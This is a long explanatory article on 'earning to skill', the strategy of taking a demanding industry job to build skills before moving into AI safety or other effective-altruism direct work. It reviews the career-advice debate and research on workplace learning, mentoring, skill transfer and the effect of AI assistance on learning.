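# Earning to Skill: Taking a Demanding Industry Job Before Direct Impact Work

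## What is earning to skill, and where did the idea come from?

Earning to skill is a career strategy in which a person takes a demanding job at a competent, ordinary company, mainly to build skill and judgement, and moves some years later into work on AI safety or another priority cause. Ruby Bloom, who then led the team that runs the online forum LessWrong, named the strategy in "Career Suggestion: Earning to Skill", a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other people call it "earning to learn". The advice is older than either name, and career advisers in the same circles have changed their minds about it more than once.

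### Basic terms

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on them. They focus largely on a few problems, including the dangers of advanced AI, pandemics, global poverty and factory farming. They call a job direct work if its own output helps with such a problem, as AI safety research and pandemic policy do. A safety researcher at a commercial AI company also does direct work, because the definition doesn't depend on the type of employer.

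Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later. The term is common in the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. *Career capital*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, divides the idea into five components. Skills and knowledge are the most important component. Connections include future collaborators, mentors and people who can open up a new field. Credentials are anything that proves ability to an employer, such as a law degree or a programmer's public code. Character covers traits such as honesty and sound judgement, which colleagues and incentives at work can strengthen or weaken. Runway is how long a person could live comfortably on savings with no income.

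The case for investing in skills early rests on how much people improve over a career. 80,000 Hours cites a large US study in which average earnings rose by about 127% between 25 and 55, and notes that the average founder of a software startup is 40. These figures show that people become more productive over decades, but they don't show whether an industry job speeds this up, because people who go straight into direct work gain experience too.

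Earning to give means taking a job that pays more than one would otherwise earn and donating much of the extra. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* limits the term to jobs the person believes are morally neutral or positive, and describes typical donations as 20% to 50% of salary, given to highly effective organisations that lack funds. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, did this for years. He and his wife, Julia Wise, aimed to give away as much as half their income and donated about $2 million over thirteen years. In *Snapshot of a career choice 10 years ago*, Wise recalls writing a LessWrong post on career choice for would-be donors before the terms "effective altruism" and "earning to give" existed, when the movement had much less money.

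### Bloom's proposal

By 2022 there seemed to be plenty of money but few jobs. Bloom wrote the post, labelled a tentative opinion, just after attending a student retreat and two conferences, in Oxford and Boston. The students at these events overwhelmingly wanted to start direct work at once, mainly in AI safety, biosecurity or community building (recruiting and supporting members of the movement). There were a decent number of these jobs, but fewer than the students Bloom was meeting. Hardly anyone talked about taking a regular industry job to learn.

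Steven Byrnes described a similar blind spot in an essay that the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) released that July. He wrote that serious members of the movement mostly discussed direct work, earning to give, and building career capital for either, for instance by getting a PhD or teaching oneself machine learning. His examples did not include working at an ordinary company. Both writers relied on impressions from conversation rather than on any count.

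Bloom's main bet was that, for many people, one to three years in a good industry workplace would add more to their lifetime contribution than the same years spent scrounging for "a direct impact job that wasn't that good". Bloom applied this even to people with short timelines, who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. But Bloom said the right choice depends heavily on the person and their opportunities, and was not advising graduates to turn down excellent offers in AI safety. Bloom also cited hiring as a reason to work in industry first, having found it much easier to judge people who had worked for a few years, despite being open to hiring promising people straight from university.

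The job must meet two conditions, which matter more than the particular industry. It has to be hard in the way that running a startup is hard, not in the way that getting up at five in the morning is. Bloom recommends taking on slightly too much responsibility, enough to feel uncomfortable and a little unqualified. The company must also be competent in at least some respects, so that the employee can learn from its people and systems. Bloom's rough test is whether customers pay for what the company makes, or, for a think tank, whether it influences policy. Every workplace Bloom knew of had some dysfunction, and part of the exercise is to work out which parts of a company are healthy and help fix the others.

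That advice closely follows Bloom's own career. After graduating in 2015, Bloom thought a new graduate with those abilities would contribute little to direct work and would grow faster elsewhere. Bloom therefore became a data scientist and then a product manager at a company instead of seeking a job at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. After a couple of years, the learning slowed and Bloom felt "useful", so Bloom quit, explored other options and soon joined the team rebuilding LessWrong, which Bloom later led.

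Bloom later credited those two years with an outsized share of the skills used every day in the LessWrong job. Most of them have little to do with data. Bloom's list includes juggling tasks of different size and urgency, explaining things to different audiences, settling conflicts with coworkers, negotiating, recognising function and dysfunction inside a company, and, last, technical data science. Bloom also had two very good mentors, one of whom gave a great deal of coaching on social relationships, and had found nobody comparable since moving to direct work.

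This evidence is one person's recollection, and Bloom did return to direct work and did well there. It cannot show what Bloom would have learned from two years at the Center for Applied Rationality instead. But it does make the proposal concrete. Bloom mostly valued ordinary professional competence, learned while working under people who already had it, and a graduate can look for that at many firms.

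### What the commenters disputed

The liveliest argument in the comments on the post was about an aside. Bloom had written that the "earning" in the name was only a play on "earning to give", and that earning to give was tentatively "dead". The reasoning, which applied to people who would donate to reducing existential risk or improving the very long-term future, was that major funders and their regranters would already pay for almost anything worthwhile in those areas if they knew about it.

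One commenter replied that the statement was false and would discourage the 15% to 20% of surveyed members who were earning to give. This commenter argued that a field short of talent can use money to attract more, through salaries, training subsidies and prizes. Others said that small early grants are valuable when they come from donors who know an applicant well. Bloom answered that a donor with good judgement could probably persuade an existing grantmaker to fund the same person. Another reader downvoted the post because it gave so little support for a bold claim, which made an otherwise useful piece harder to share.

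Over a year after publication, someone defended Bloom by saying that the claim had needed less justification when it was written. Critics replied that it had always needed justification, since nobody had asked how long the funding would last. By then, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours had stopped presenting FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model of earning to give. The critics had the stronger argument. But the case for learning in industry doesn't depend on this dispute, because a job can teach a person just as much whether or not charities are short of money.

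Bloom did retract a related remark, that the earning part "doesn't actually matter anymore". In a correction inserted in the post, Bloom says that it matters for building up savings (runway, in the terms of the five components). Savings let a person explore options without first having to find a job or win a grant, and financial security is good for psychological well-being.

One commenter agreed that young members should first gain some maturity and general professional skill, but guessed that the companies able to teach them are largely big, famous and well paying. Applicants also find it very hard to tell from outside what a workplace is like, since job descriptions, interviews and company websites rarely describe the drawbacks honestly. A graduate who accepted Bloom's argument would therefore apply to the same well-known firms as before. Another commenter read Bloom as preferring successful-looking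 startups to large companies, which fits the example of a hard job, but good startups would still be hard to recognise. A commenter who advised software developers similarly predicted that readers would already want to build skill, but would struggle to find good mentors or to know whether a company was as good as its recruiters claimed.

The name also remained unsettled. The same adviser proposed "earn to learn", crediting it to Ben West, but another reader thought the phrase suggested saving up to pay for courses. Some people still used the phrase. In *An Earn to Learn Pledge*, West and McCurdy (2023) used "earning to learn" to mean building career capital at workplaces without an altruistic mission, and suggested a pledge to keep people who do this engaged. One commenter there already described herself as earning to learn, while another had seen "earning to skill" in writing but never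 heard it in conversation.

### How it differs from neighbouring paths

Earning to skill and earning to give can look identical from the outside, but they do good in different ways. Kaufman wrote software at Google, donated heavily, and left in 2022 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. A colleague might have made the same move without donating anything. Someone earning to give does good by donating while in the job, so a higher salary is a reason to take the job and to stay. Someone earning to skill does most of their good after leaving, so they should accept lower pay for a better mentor and think about leaving once the learning slows, as Bloom did. People can combine the two, and 80,000 Hours suggests that donating may help someone building skills in a well-paid job stay engaged with social impact.

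Graduate school is another way to prepare, and it is the usual route into some research careers. It tends to provide specialist knowledge and a formal credential, whereas the skills on Bloom's list come from working with colleagues on projects that a company needs finished. But graduate school can go wrong too. 80,000 Hours describes how Lauren Kuhns continued from a master's in psychology to a PhD despite her doubts, left academia as soon as she finished, and found that the degree did little to help her get the jobs that interested her.

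A lasting career in industry starts the same way as earning to skill, except that the person stays. Staying can be a reasonable choice, since a senior executive may have more influence than a newcomer to a small nonprofit, but it needs a separate justification based on what the senior position makes possible. Without one, someone who planned to leave after two years and is still there after ten is no longer following the strategy.

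### The advice before and after Bloom

Bloom acknowledged that others had already advocated the idea. In *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, a career profile for 80,000 Hours, Beckstead (2015) called consulting a promising path that offers good career capital and keeps options open. He suggested it to people with strong academic records who were unsure of their long-term plans or had no immediate high-impact alternative. 80,000 Hours' early career guide also featured prestigious corporate jobs prominently.

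Within a few years the staff regretted this advice. The December 2017 entry in 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list of the organisation's errors, reports that engaged readers were concentrating on consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship. The staff thought these were rarely the best early options for anyone focused on the organisation's top problems. They distinguished flexible career capital, which is useful in many paths, from narrow career capital, which is useful in a few. In their view, consulting builds the flexible kind, but someone who already knows which problem to work on usually gains more from knowledge and contacts in that area, and can often acquire them in a job that does good at the same time. The staff also believed that several fields urgently needed committed people, which made it less valuable to train first and arrive later. They planned to publish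 a clarification in January 2018. A year later they had drafted two major articles but published neither, and the old advice was still online.

The correction came from Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups* (2019). Todd still considered consulting good for career capital, but he estimated that someone who could get an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65% chance of finding something better through a wider search. This was a judgement not based on a data set, though Todd had some experience to draw on. Over seven years, 80,000 Hours had watched a number of people enter prestigious corporate jobs and then return to directly useful projects. In most cases they did not seem to have gained more useful skills, or reached higher positions, than people who had focused on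 impact throughout, though Todd added that they were not obviously worse off either. Lewis Bollard, who spent a year at the consulting firm Bain before working on farm animal welfare at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that he had mainly learned about very particular business sectors.

These are advisers' impressions of people they knew. The advisers gave no counts, and the people who chose corporate jobs may already have differed from the others. Still, these impressions are the closest thing to a track record that anyone in this debate had offered, and they are evidence against the assumption that a famous employer speeds up a career.

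Todd's objections apply less to Bloom's version of the detour, because Todd objected mainly to jobs taken for general prestige. His list of better options includes promising startups with impressive colleagues, where a new employee can learn management or operations by doing them. Such a startup meets both of Bloom's conditions, though Todd would prefer it to work in a relevant field such as AI or bioengineering, while Bloom thinks the field matters less than the difficulty of the job and the quality of the company. In the same year, Richard Ngo (2019) defended outside experience more broadly in *The career and the community*, arguing that most members of the community should build career capital before trying to do good directly.

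By 2024 the advisers were worried about the opposite mistake. Hilton (2024), in *80,000 Hours' new series on building skills*, wrote that many readers had come away underrating career capital and choosing jobs for their immediate impact. He summarised the organisation's advice as "build useful skills". The advice has gone back and forth since 2015 partly because the organisation changed its views, for instance about which problems matter most and how useful donations are, and partly because it was correcting whatever its readers had most recently taken too far. These corrections make any single article a poor guide to its settled opinion.

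The 2026 guide addresses both groups of readers. 80,000 Hours tells the story of Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight from university, soon found that she could advance no further, and went back to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have ended up ahead if she had started there. The guide then warns against gathering generic credentials or staying in a corporate job when meaningful work was possible much sooner, and adds that the speed of change in AI makes such delay worse. It gives the example of a graduate choosing between two years at a nonprofit and two years at the professional services firm Deloitte followed by a move to a nonprofit. Deloitte makes sense only if the graduate then joins the nonprofit at a significantly more senior level. Even that comparison can make the corporate job look better than it is, because the graduate would have spent the same two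 years at the nonprofit learning about the problem and meeting the people who work on it.

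## What makes a job teach a person a lot?

Bloom's two conditions were that the job must be hard and the company must be competent. Research on learning at work partly supports both. It also suggests a third condition, which Bloom's own job happened to meet. Employees need to find out what they are getting wrong while they can still do something about it. None of the studies followed people who planned to move into direct work. They covered managers on part-time MBA courses, German and Spanish employees, and volunteers in short experiments.

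### How hard should the job be?

The most direct evidence on difficulty comes from *Developing Leaders via Experience* (DeRue and Wellman, 2009). DeRue and Wellman recruited 99 middle and senior managers from more than 80 organisations through the executive and weekend MBA programmes of a large university in the American Midwest. In interviews, the managers described work experiences from the past year, ideally two that had greatly improved them as leaders and two that had set them back. Some weeks later, they rated how challenging each experience had been. Their supervisors then separately rated how much each experience had improved 21 skills, including critical thinking, persuasion and allocating resources. Not everyone completed every stage, so the final data covered 225 experiences from 60 managers.

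An experience counted as challenging if it involved unfamiliar work, high responsibility, changing how an organisation does things, influencing people outside one's authority, or leading a diverse team. Bloom similarly advises taking on slightly too much responsibility.

Each manager supplied several experiences, so DeRue and Wellman could compare a manager's harder experiences with the same manager's easier ones. By the supervisors' ratings, managers learned more from the harder ones. Differences in challenge accounted for about a third of the variation in how much the same person learned from one experience to the next. Because each manager is compared with himself or herself, the result can't simply reflect talented people getting harder assignments and also learning more.

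But each further step in difficulty added less. DeRue and Wellman describe an optimal level of challenge, beyond which more challenge interferes with learning. Their fitted curve for the average manager, though, flattens but keeps rising across the whole five-point scale. On these data, very hard work teaches less than it could, but it doesn't usually make people worse.

The managers interviewed described jobs that varied widely in difficulty. At the easy end, one manager tested a fractured bearing for a client and called the job "run-of-the-mill stuff". Another ran two facilities for two weeks while both the shop floor manager and the company's president were away, which was difficult but manageable. A third found a way to keep supplying parts to a departing client from a plant that was about to close, and won $2.6 million of new business. At the hard end, a manager took over a project two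 months after it had started, with an unfamiliar client, industry, team and process. This manager miscommunicated with the client, delivered very late, and recalled having "no time to think".

DeRue and Wellman explain the flattening by the limits of attention. A new and difficult situation at first makes people more alert, which helps them learn. As the number of unfamiliar things grows, they have to keep more in mind at once. They also start to worry about failing and being judged, which takes attention away from understanding the problem. They then find it hard to tell which information matters, so they may get through the project without working out what caused the trouble.

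Feedback should help because people who get it know how they are doing, which settles at least one of those worries. Consistent with this, the flattening was clear among managers who reported little feedback at work, while those who reported plenty kept gaining from harder experiences. DeRue and Wellman also expected that a strong desire to learn would help, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Nearly all of these MBA students scored near the top of the scale for desire to learn, which made a difference hard to detect.

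This is decent evidence that a demanding job with feedback teaches a lot, but it isn't proof. The managers reported how much feedback they got in general, and nobody assigned it at random, so employers that give plenty of feedback may also be better in other ways. Supervisors may have based their ratings on the popular belief that stretch assignments teach the most. The managers were also 33 on average and had spent five years with their employers, whereas a new graduate has more to learn but probably gets overwhelmed sooner.

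*Recasting Leadership Development* (2009), a paper from the University of Southern California, cautions that one can work out what an assignment could teach largely by logic, but it is difficult to know whether a particular person will learn it. The paper recommends adding feedback on the person's learning progress, and sometimes coaching, to challenging assignments.

### Does experience count as practice?

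K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied experts for 30 years, distinguished simply doing an activity from what he called deliberate practice. This means working on a specific weakness, usually with exercises chosen by a teacher, getting immediate feedback and trying again, as a violinist does when repeating a difficult passage under a teacher's eye. An employee who writes the same kind of report every month mostly isn't practising in this sense. 80,000 Hours cites Ericsson's finding that almost every expert had a great mentor, and advises readers to look for jobs that push them to improve and provide a lot of feedback.

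Other psychologists doubted that practice explains as much as Ericsson thought. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies. Deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Few of the results concerned professions, so the last figure is the least certain.

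Ericsson replied that many of these studies had counted hours of activities that lacked a teacher, individual goals or immediate feedback, and so hadn't measured deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reanalysed the studies that they thought met the original definition. They estimated that practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

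The dispute is largely about what counts as practice, but on either view, two years at a company don't guarantee much improvement. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, hours of practice are a very poor predictor of who is good at a profession. If Ericsson is right, the hours have to include a teacher and prompt correction, which few jobs provide by default. The figure for professions doesn't show that practice is useless, however. If every accountant in a sample has practised a great deal, practice will explain few of the differences between them, even though they all learned their trade through it.

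### What does a competent company add?

Economists have used wage records to test whether employees learn from good colleagues. *Learning from Coworkers* (Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg, 2021) used German administrative data on everyone employed at a sample of workplaces. Employees with higher-paid co-workers later had faster wage growth, and this link was mostly due to the colleagues who earned more than they did.

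The economists estimated the value of this learning using a model in which people accept somewhat lower pay to work with colleagues who can teach them something. They estimated that learning makes up between 4% and 9% of workers' total compensation. This is an average over the entire workforce, including people near retirement, so the share is probably larger for a 23-year-old.

Such evidence is hard to interpret because a firm full of highly paid engineers will tend to hire graduates who would have improved quickly anywhere. Wages can also rise for reasons other than skill, for instance because a famous employer looks good on a CV.

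*Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers* (Arellano-Bover, 2024) deals with the selection problem more directly, using Spanish social security records. Large firms do more of the hiring in some places and years than in others, even when the economy is equally strong. Two equally able young people can therefore have different chances of starting at a large firm, depending on where and when they begin looking. Using these differences, Arellano-Bover found that a larger first employer substantially raised long-term income. The benefit continued after people changed employers, and further evidence suggested that large firms offer better opportunities to develop skills.

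This gives some support to the commenter on Bloom's post who guessed that the companies able to teach young people are mostly big and well known. But firm size is only a rough guide to competence, and plenty of large firms give new staff dull work. Both studies also measure learning by later earnings, so they can't show whether anyone had a mentor or whether the skills that raised wages would be useful to a charity or research group.

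### How do mentors and customers expose mistakes?

An example shows how a mentor helps someone learn, which the statistics don't show. Suppose nobody acts on an analyst's reports. The analyst assumes the managers aren't interested in data and makes the next report more thorough. A mentor who sits in on the presentation sees that the recommendation comes after twenty minutes on method, when most of the audience has stopped listening. The mentor says so and shows the analyst how to open with the decision the managers have to make. The analyst tries this at the next meeting while the mentor watches, and afterwards they discuss what still went wrong.

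The analyst would have struggled to find this fault alone, because the inexperience that caused it also made it hard to notice. Putting more effort into the wrong things would have made the reports worse. The mentor could help only because they saw the work, were good at what the analyst was bad at, and were willing to say something awkward. The analyst also needed another meeting soon afterwards to try out the advice. A senior colleague who discusses careers with a new employee over a monthly lunch provides very little of this help.

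Mentors also have to hold back. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. A good mentor eventually notices that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and adjusts how much they help.

Customers also correct wrong beliefs about what will work. Suppose a product manager thinks small firms are cancelling their subscriptions because the software can't produce invoices. The team spends two months adding invoices, but the firms keep cancelling at the same rate. The manager now knows the explanation was wrong or incomplete, even if colleagues politely agreed with it, and can ring former customers to ask why they left.

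This is a reason to take seriously Bloom's rough test of a competent company, whether customers pay for what it makes. But a company's revenue depends on many people's decisions, the state of the economy and the weakness of competitors, so a firm can make money for years while a junior employee draws the wrong lessons from its success. An employee can learn more from results close to their own decisions, such as whether anyone uses a feature they proposed. It also helps to write down a prediction beforehand, since people easily persuade themselves later that they expected whatever happened.

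### Can a job teach judgement?

Technique is knowing how to do a task, such as writing a database query, while judgement is deciding which tasks are worth doing, whom to trust and when to stop. Several of the skills Bloom gained from industry are closer to judgement, including recognising function and dysfunction inside a company.

DeRue and Wellman's exploratory analysis of four groups of skills gives some indirect evidence on this. For interpersonal and business skills, such as persuasion and allocating resources, harder experiences taught more, but the gains again levelled off. Strategic skills, such as problem-solving and seeing how the parts of an organisation affect each other, rose steadily with challenge. Cognitive skills, which included critical thinking and gathering information, showed no significant relationship with challenge. DeRue and Wellman suggest that experienced managers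 had developed these skills earlier in their careers. The result for strategic skills is mildly encouraging, though supervisors may give high marks for strategy to anyone whose project happened to turn out well.

Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what happens next, and the person must have enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally can't, however experienced and confident they are.

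By this standard, one to three years in industry should improve some kinds of judgement much more than others. An employee will estimate how long a piece of work will take dozens of times, and will soon see how wrong each estimate was. They will also guess many times whether a colleague will deliver on a promise or whether a customer has understood an explanation, and soon find out. But they may see only one or two decisions to enter a new market or restructure a department, and may have left before the results are clear. A mentor can explain the reasoning behind such a decision, which helps the employee think about similar ones but doesn't test whether the reasoning was right.

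### What does AI assistance do to learning at work?

Bloom worked in industry before AI systems could write software. An employee in the same job today can hand much of it to an AI system, and might then finish a hard task without struggling with it. Researchers have started to test how this affects learning, and their results conflict.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, set up a task much like one a new employee might face. They paid 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once in Python, to complete two tasks with it. The programmers had 35 minutes to finish as fast as they could, with instructions and web search. A random half also had an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solutions on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

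The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a gap of 17%, or two grade points. The group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors come up only when a programmer misunderstands how Trio works, so fixing them requires learning the ideas the quiz covered. The biggest gap in scores was on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that employees who supervise AI-written software need more than most.

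Scores also varied enormously within the AI group. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
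| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also took about an hour and tested a single package, Trio, which none of the participants needed for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which do far more of the work than GPT-4o did in a chat window, to reduce learning further, though they didn't test this.

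Liu and colleagues also found harm from AI assistance, in randomised trials of fraction problems and reading comprehension with 1,222 people in total. In the first trial, people worked through 12 fraction problems and then tried three more without help. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 that already had the solutions. That group solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped about twice as many. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the early problems. This removed more weak participants from the control group, because those in the AI group could get through the early problems with the assistant's help. A second trial, which screened everyone with a test beforehand, found a much smaller gap (71% compared with 77%) and no significant difference in how often people skipped.

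The harm in the second trial was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. People who had access to the assistant but never used it did best, solving 89%. An unused assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same differences could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

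By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that estimate is less certain. Some students in the AI group broke the rules and looked things up during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody did so in the second session.

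Again, how students used AI seemed to matter. The few who had it write their essays got much better marks on the day, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their gain on the test. Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. On average, AI improved scores by 0.19 standard deviations, a modest gain.

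A likely reason for the conflict is that participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish quickly and paid a flat fee, and Liu and colleagues did not reward correct answers. Most jobs resemble the programming experiment, since employers pay for finished work and set deadlines. Someone who takes a job to learn has a reason to act more like the students, but their manager may not share that reason.

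Trials with professionals and trainees have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes report a trial by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. According to Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, it tested a specialised tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, together with training in how to use it. Senior lawyers did better work afterwards without the tool, but junior lawyers didn't. If this holds in other fields, it weakens the case for earning to skill, because people who take an industry job first are usually juniors. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, however, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a legal task did better at later stages, even without it. According to Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal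 Reasoning* (2026), the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

People can't easily tell which of these is happening to them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who used AI did better while they had it but showed no reliable advantage once it was gone. They still rated their unaided work as more successful than the control group rated theirs. Among 97 participants, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. An employee who judges their progress by how much they get done could easily make the same mistake.

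Studies that follow people for years show cause and effect less clearly. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which of them reached supervised in-person contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the idea that people qualified if they used AI alongside practice but not if they used it instead. Experienced workers may also lose skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several hospitals in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, though other things may also have changed at those hospitals.

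AI can also affect learning at work by changing who does which tasks. Interviews with software engineers in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggest that senior staff now use AI for routine coding, debugging and documentation that they used to give juniors. One senior engineer, whose company had let many juniors go, asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" Another thought juniors' work and learning hadn't really changed. The interviews can't show how common either experience is. But they describe a problem that careful use of AI wouldn't solve, because juniors can't learn from tasks they aren't given.

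Nobody has yet measured how much a new employee learns over two years in a job where everyone uses AI, which is the outcome that matters most here. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that most experiments used short tasks, students or a single occupation, and calls for long studies in real workplaces. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues) is a randomised trial in a group closer to new employees, final-year IT apprentices in Germany who split their time between school and an employer. It is designed to show whether AI lets apprentices take on a wider range of tasks, and whether they still understand the work.

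## Do skills from industry carry over, or does direct work teach them faster?

A person can learn plenty in industry that is no use to a charity or a safety research group. Direct work gives them practice at the tasks they will need to do well. An industry job builds more useful skill only if enough of the learning carries over and the training is good enough to make up for what doesn't.

### General and specific skills

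Economists usually start from the distinction between general and specific training in Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). General training makes a person more productive at many firms. A doctor who trains at one hospital can use the same skills at another. Specific training helps more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere, as when a new employee learns how that firm is organised. Much training at work is a mixture of the two. A product manager might spend two years learning how to settle disputes between engineers and salespeople, and which vice-president has to approve a price change. The knowledge about the vice-president loses its value when the manager leaves the firm.

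Becker also worked out who pays for each kind. If a firm pays to teach a general skill, it must then match what rivals would offer the newly skilled employee, so it never gets its money back. In a competitive market, employees therefore pay for general training themselves, through lower wages:

wage during training = what the employee could otherwise produce − cost of the training

One argument for the detour is that outside employers bear the cost of training people who later move to direct work, as Adekoya, Tan and Michael B note in a critique of career capital written for a contest called the Red Team Challenge. On Becker's theory, though, the employees bear much of that cost. Employers do sometimes pay. Becker's example is the American military, which trained pilots at its own expense and then lost many to better-paid civilian jobs. At the time, well over 90% of American commercial airline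 pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Whoever pays for the training, a small charity that hires someone already trained saves the time its senior staff would have spent teaching a beginner.

### How much does experience lose when the work changes?

Becker's distinction concerns firms, but people who leave industry for direct work often change occupation too. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured what experience is worth after such a change. They used surveys that asked German employees which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, selling, teaching or managing staff. They then calculated how far apart any two occupations are:

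distance = 1 − Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² × Σ bⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is the share of people in one occupation who do task j, and bⱼ is the share in the other. A distance of 0 means they have the same mix of tasks, and 1 means they share no tasks. Paper making and printing are almost identical by this measure (0.002), while banking and unskilled construction work are the furthest apart.

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records of West German men's jobs and wages from 1975 to 2001. Men who changed occupation mostly moved to similar ones, and their old wages predicted their new wages better when the tasks were alike. Among university graduates, the correlation between old and new wages was about 0.37 for the closest tenth of moves and 0.15 for the most distant tenth.

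They also estimated how much a graduate's wage would fall if his job disappeared after ten years in the same occupation. It would fall by about 12% even if he found work with similar tasks, and by about 30% if he moved to a very different occupation.

A detour into industry usually lasts only a few years, which limits the wage loss from changing occupations. The estimated loss grows in proportion to the time spent in the old occupation, so after two years it would be roughly 2.5% for a move to a similar occupation and 6% for a move to a very different one. The same estimates suggest that two years of work raise a graduate's wage by around 13%. The graduate would keep about four-fifths of that gain after a similar move and just over half after a very distant one. If wages measure skill fairly, industry would have to teach skills about a quarter faster than direct work to match it after a similar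 move, and more than 80% faster after a very distant one. These figures are rough extrapolations, but they show that the choice of industry job can matter a lot.

Men may have made distant moves because no similar employer wanted them, which would make distance appear to lower wages more than it does. Gathmann and Schönberg therefore looked separately at men who lost their jobs when a plant closed, since a closure doesn't suggest that they were bad at their work. Experience of similar tasks still raised these men's wages, though they had some choice about which job to take next. As in the studies of co-workers and first employers, wages are only a rough measure of skill. Adekoya and colleagues suggest that earnings may rise with age partly because of social hierarchy rather than competence.

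Gathmann and Schönberg also found little evidence that people in the same occupation do different tasks in different industries. An accountant at a charity does much the same work as one at a bank. So someone who changes cause but keeps the same kind of job may lose less than someone who changes roles within one sector. But the survey didn't measure whether the accountant understands the problem the charity works on well enough to give good advice.

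### Three moves into direct work

Gathmann and Schönberg's 64 occupations are too broad to have separate entries for AI safety engineering or running a small charity. A reader would have to compare the tasks directly to judge how much either differs from an industry job.

A software engineer who joins a safety research team probably has the least to learn. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson about how they entered the field as engineers, Ziegler said that OpenAI's safety team had just opened a job for a software engineer that required no machine learning experience. The new person might build a website to collect training data from people, or make the team's experiments run faster. Engineers at ordinary companies do very similar work. AI systems now do much of it, so deciding what to build and checking that it works may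 be the more useful skills to carry over.

The engineer would still have to learn some things that most companies don't teach. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, and specialist tools for testing AI models and studying their inner workings. It adds that good research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, takes a long time to build. Olsson distinguished safety problems that needed only good engineers from those that nobody yet had a reliable method for solving. Two years of commercial programming would help much less with the second kind.

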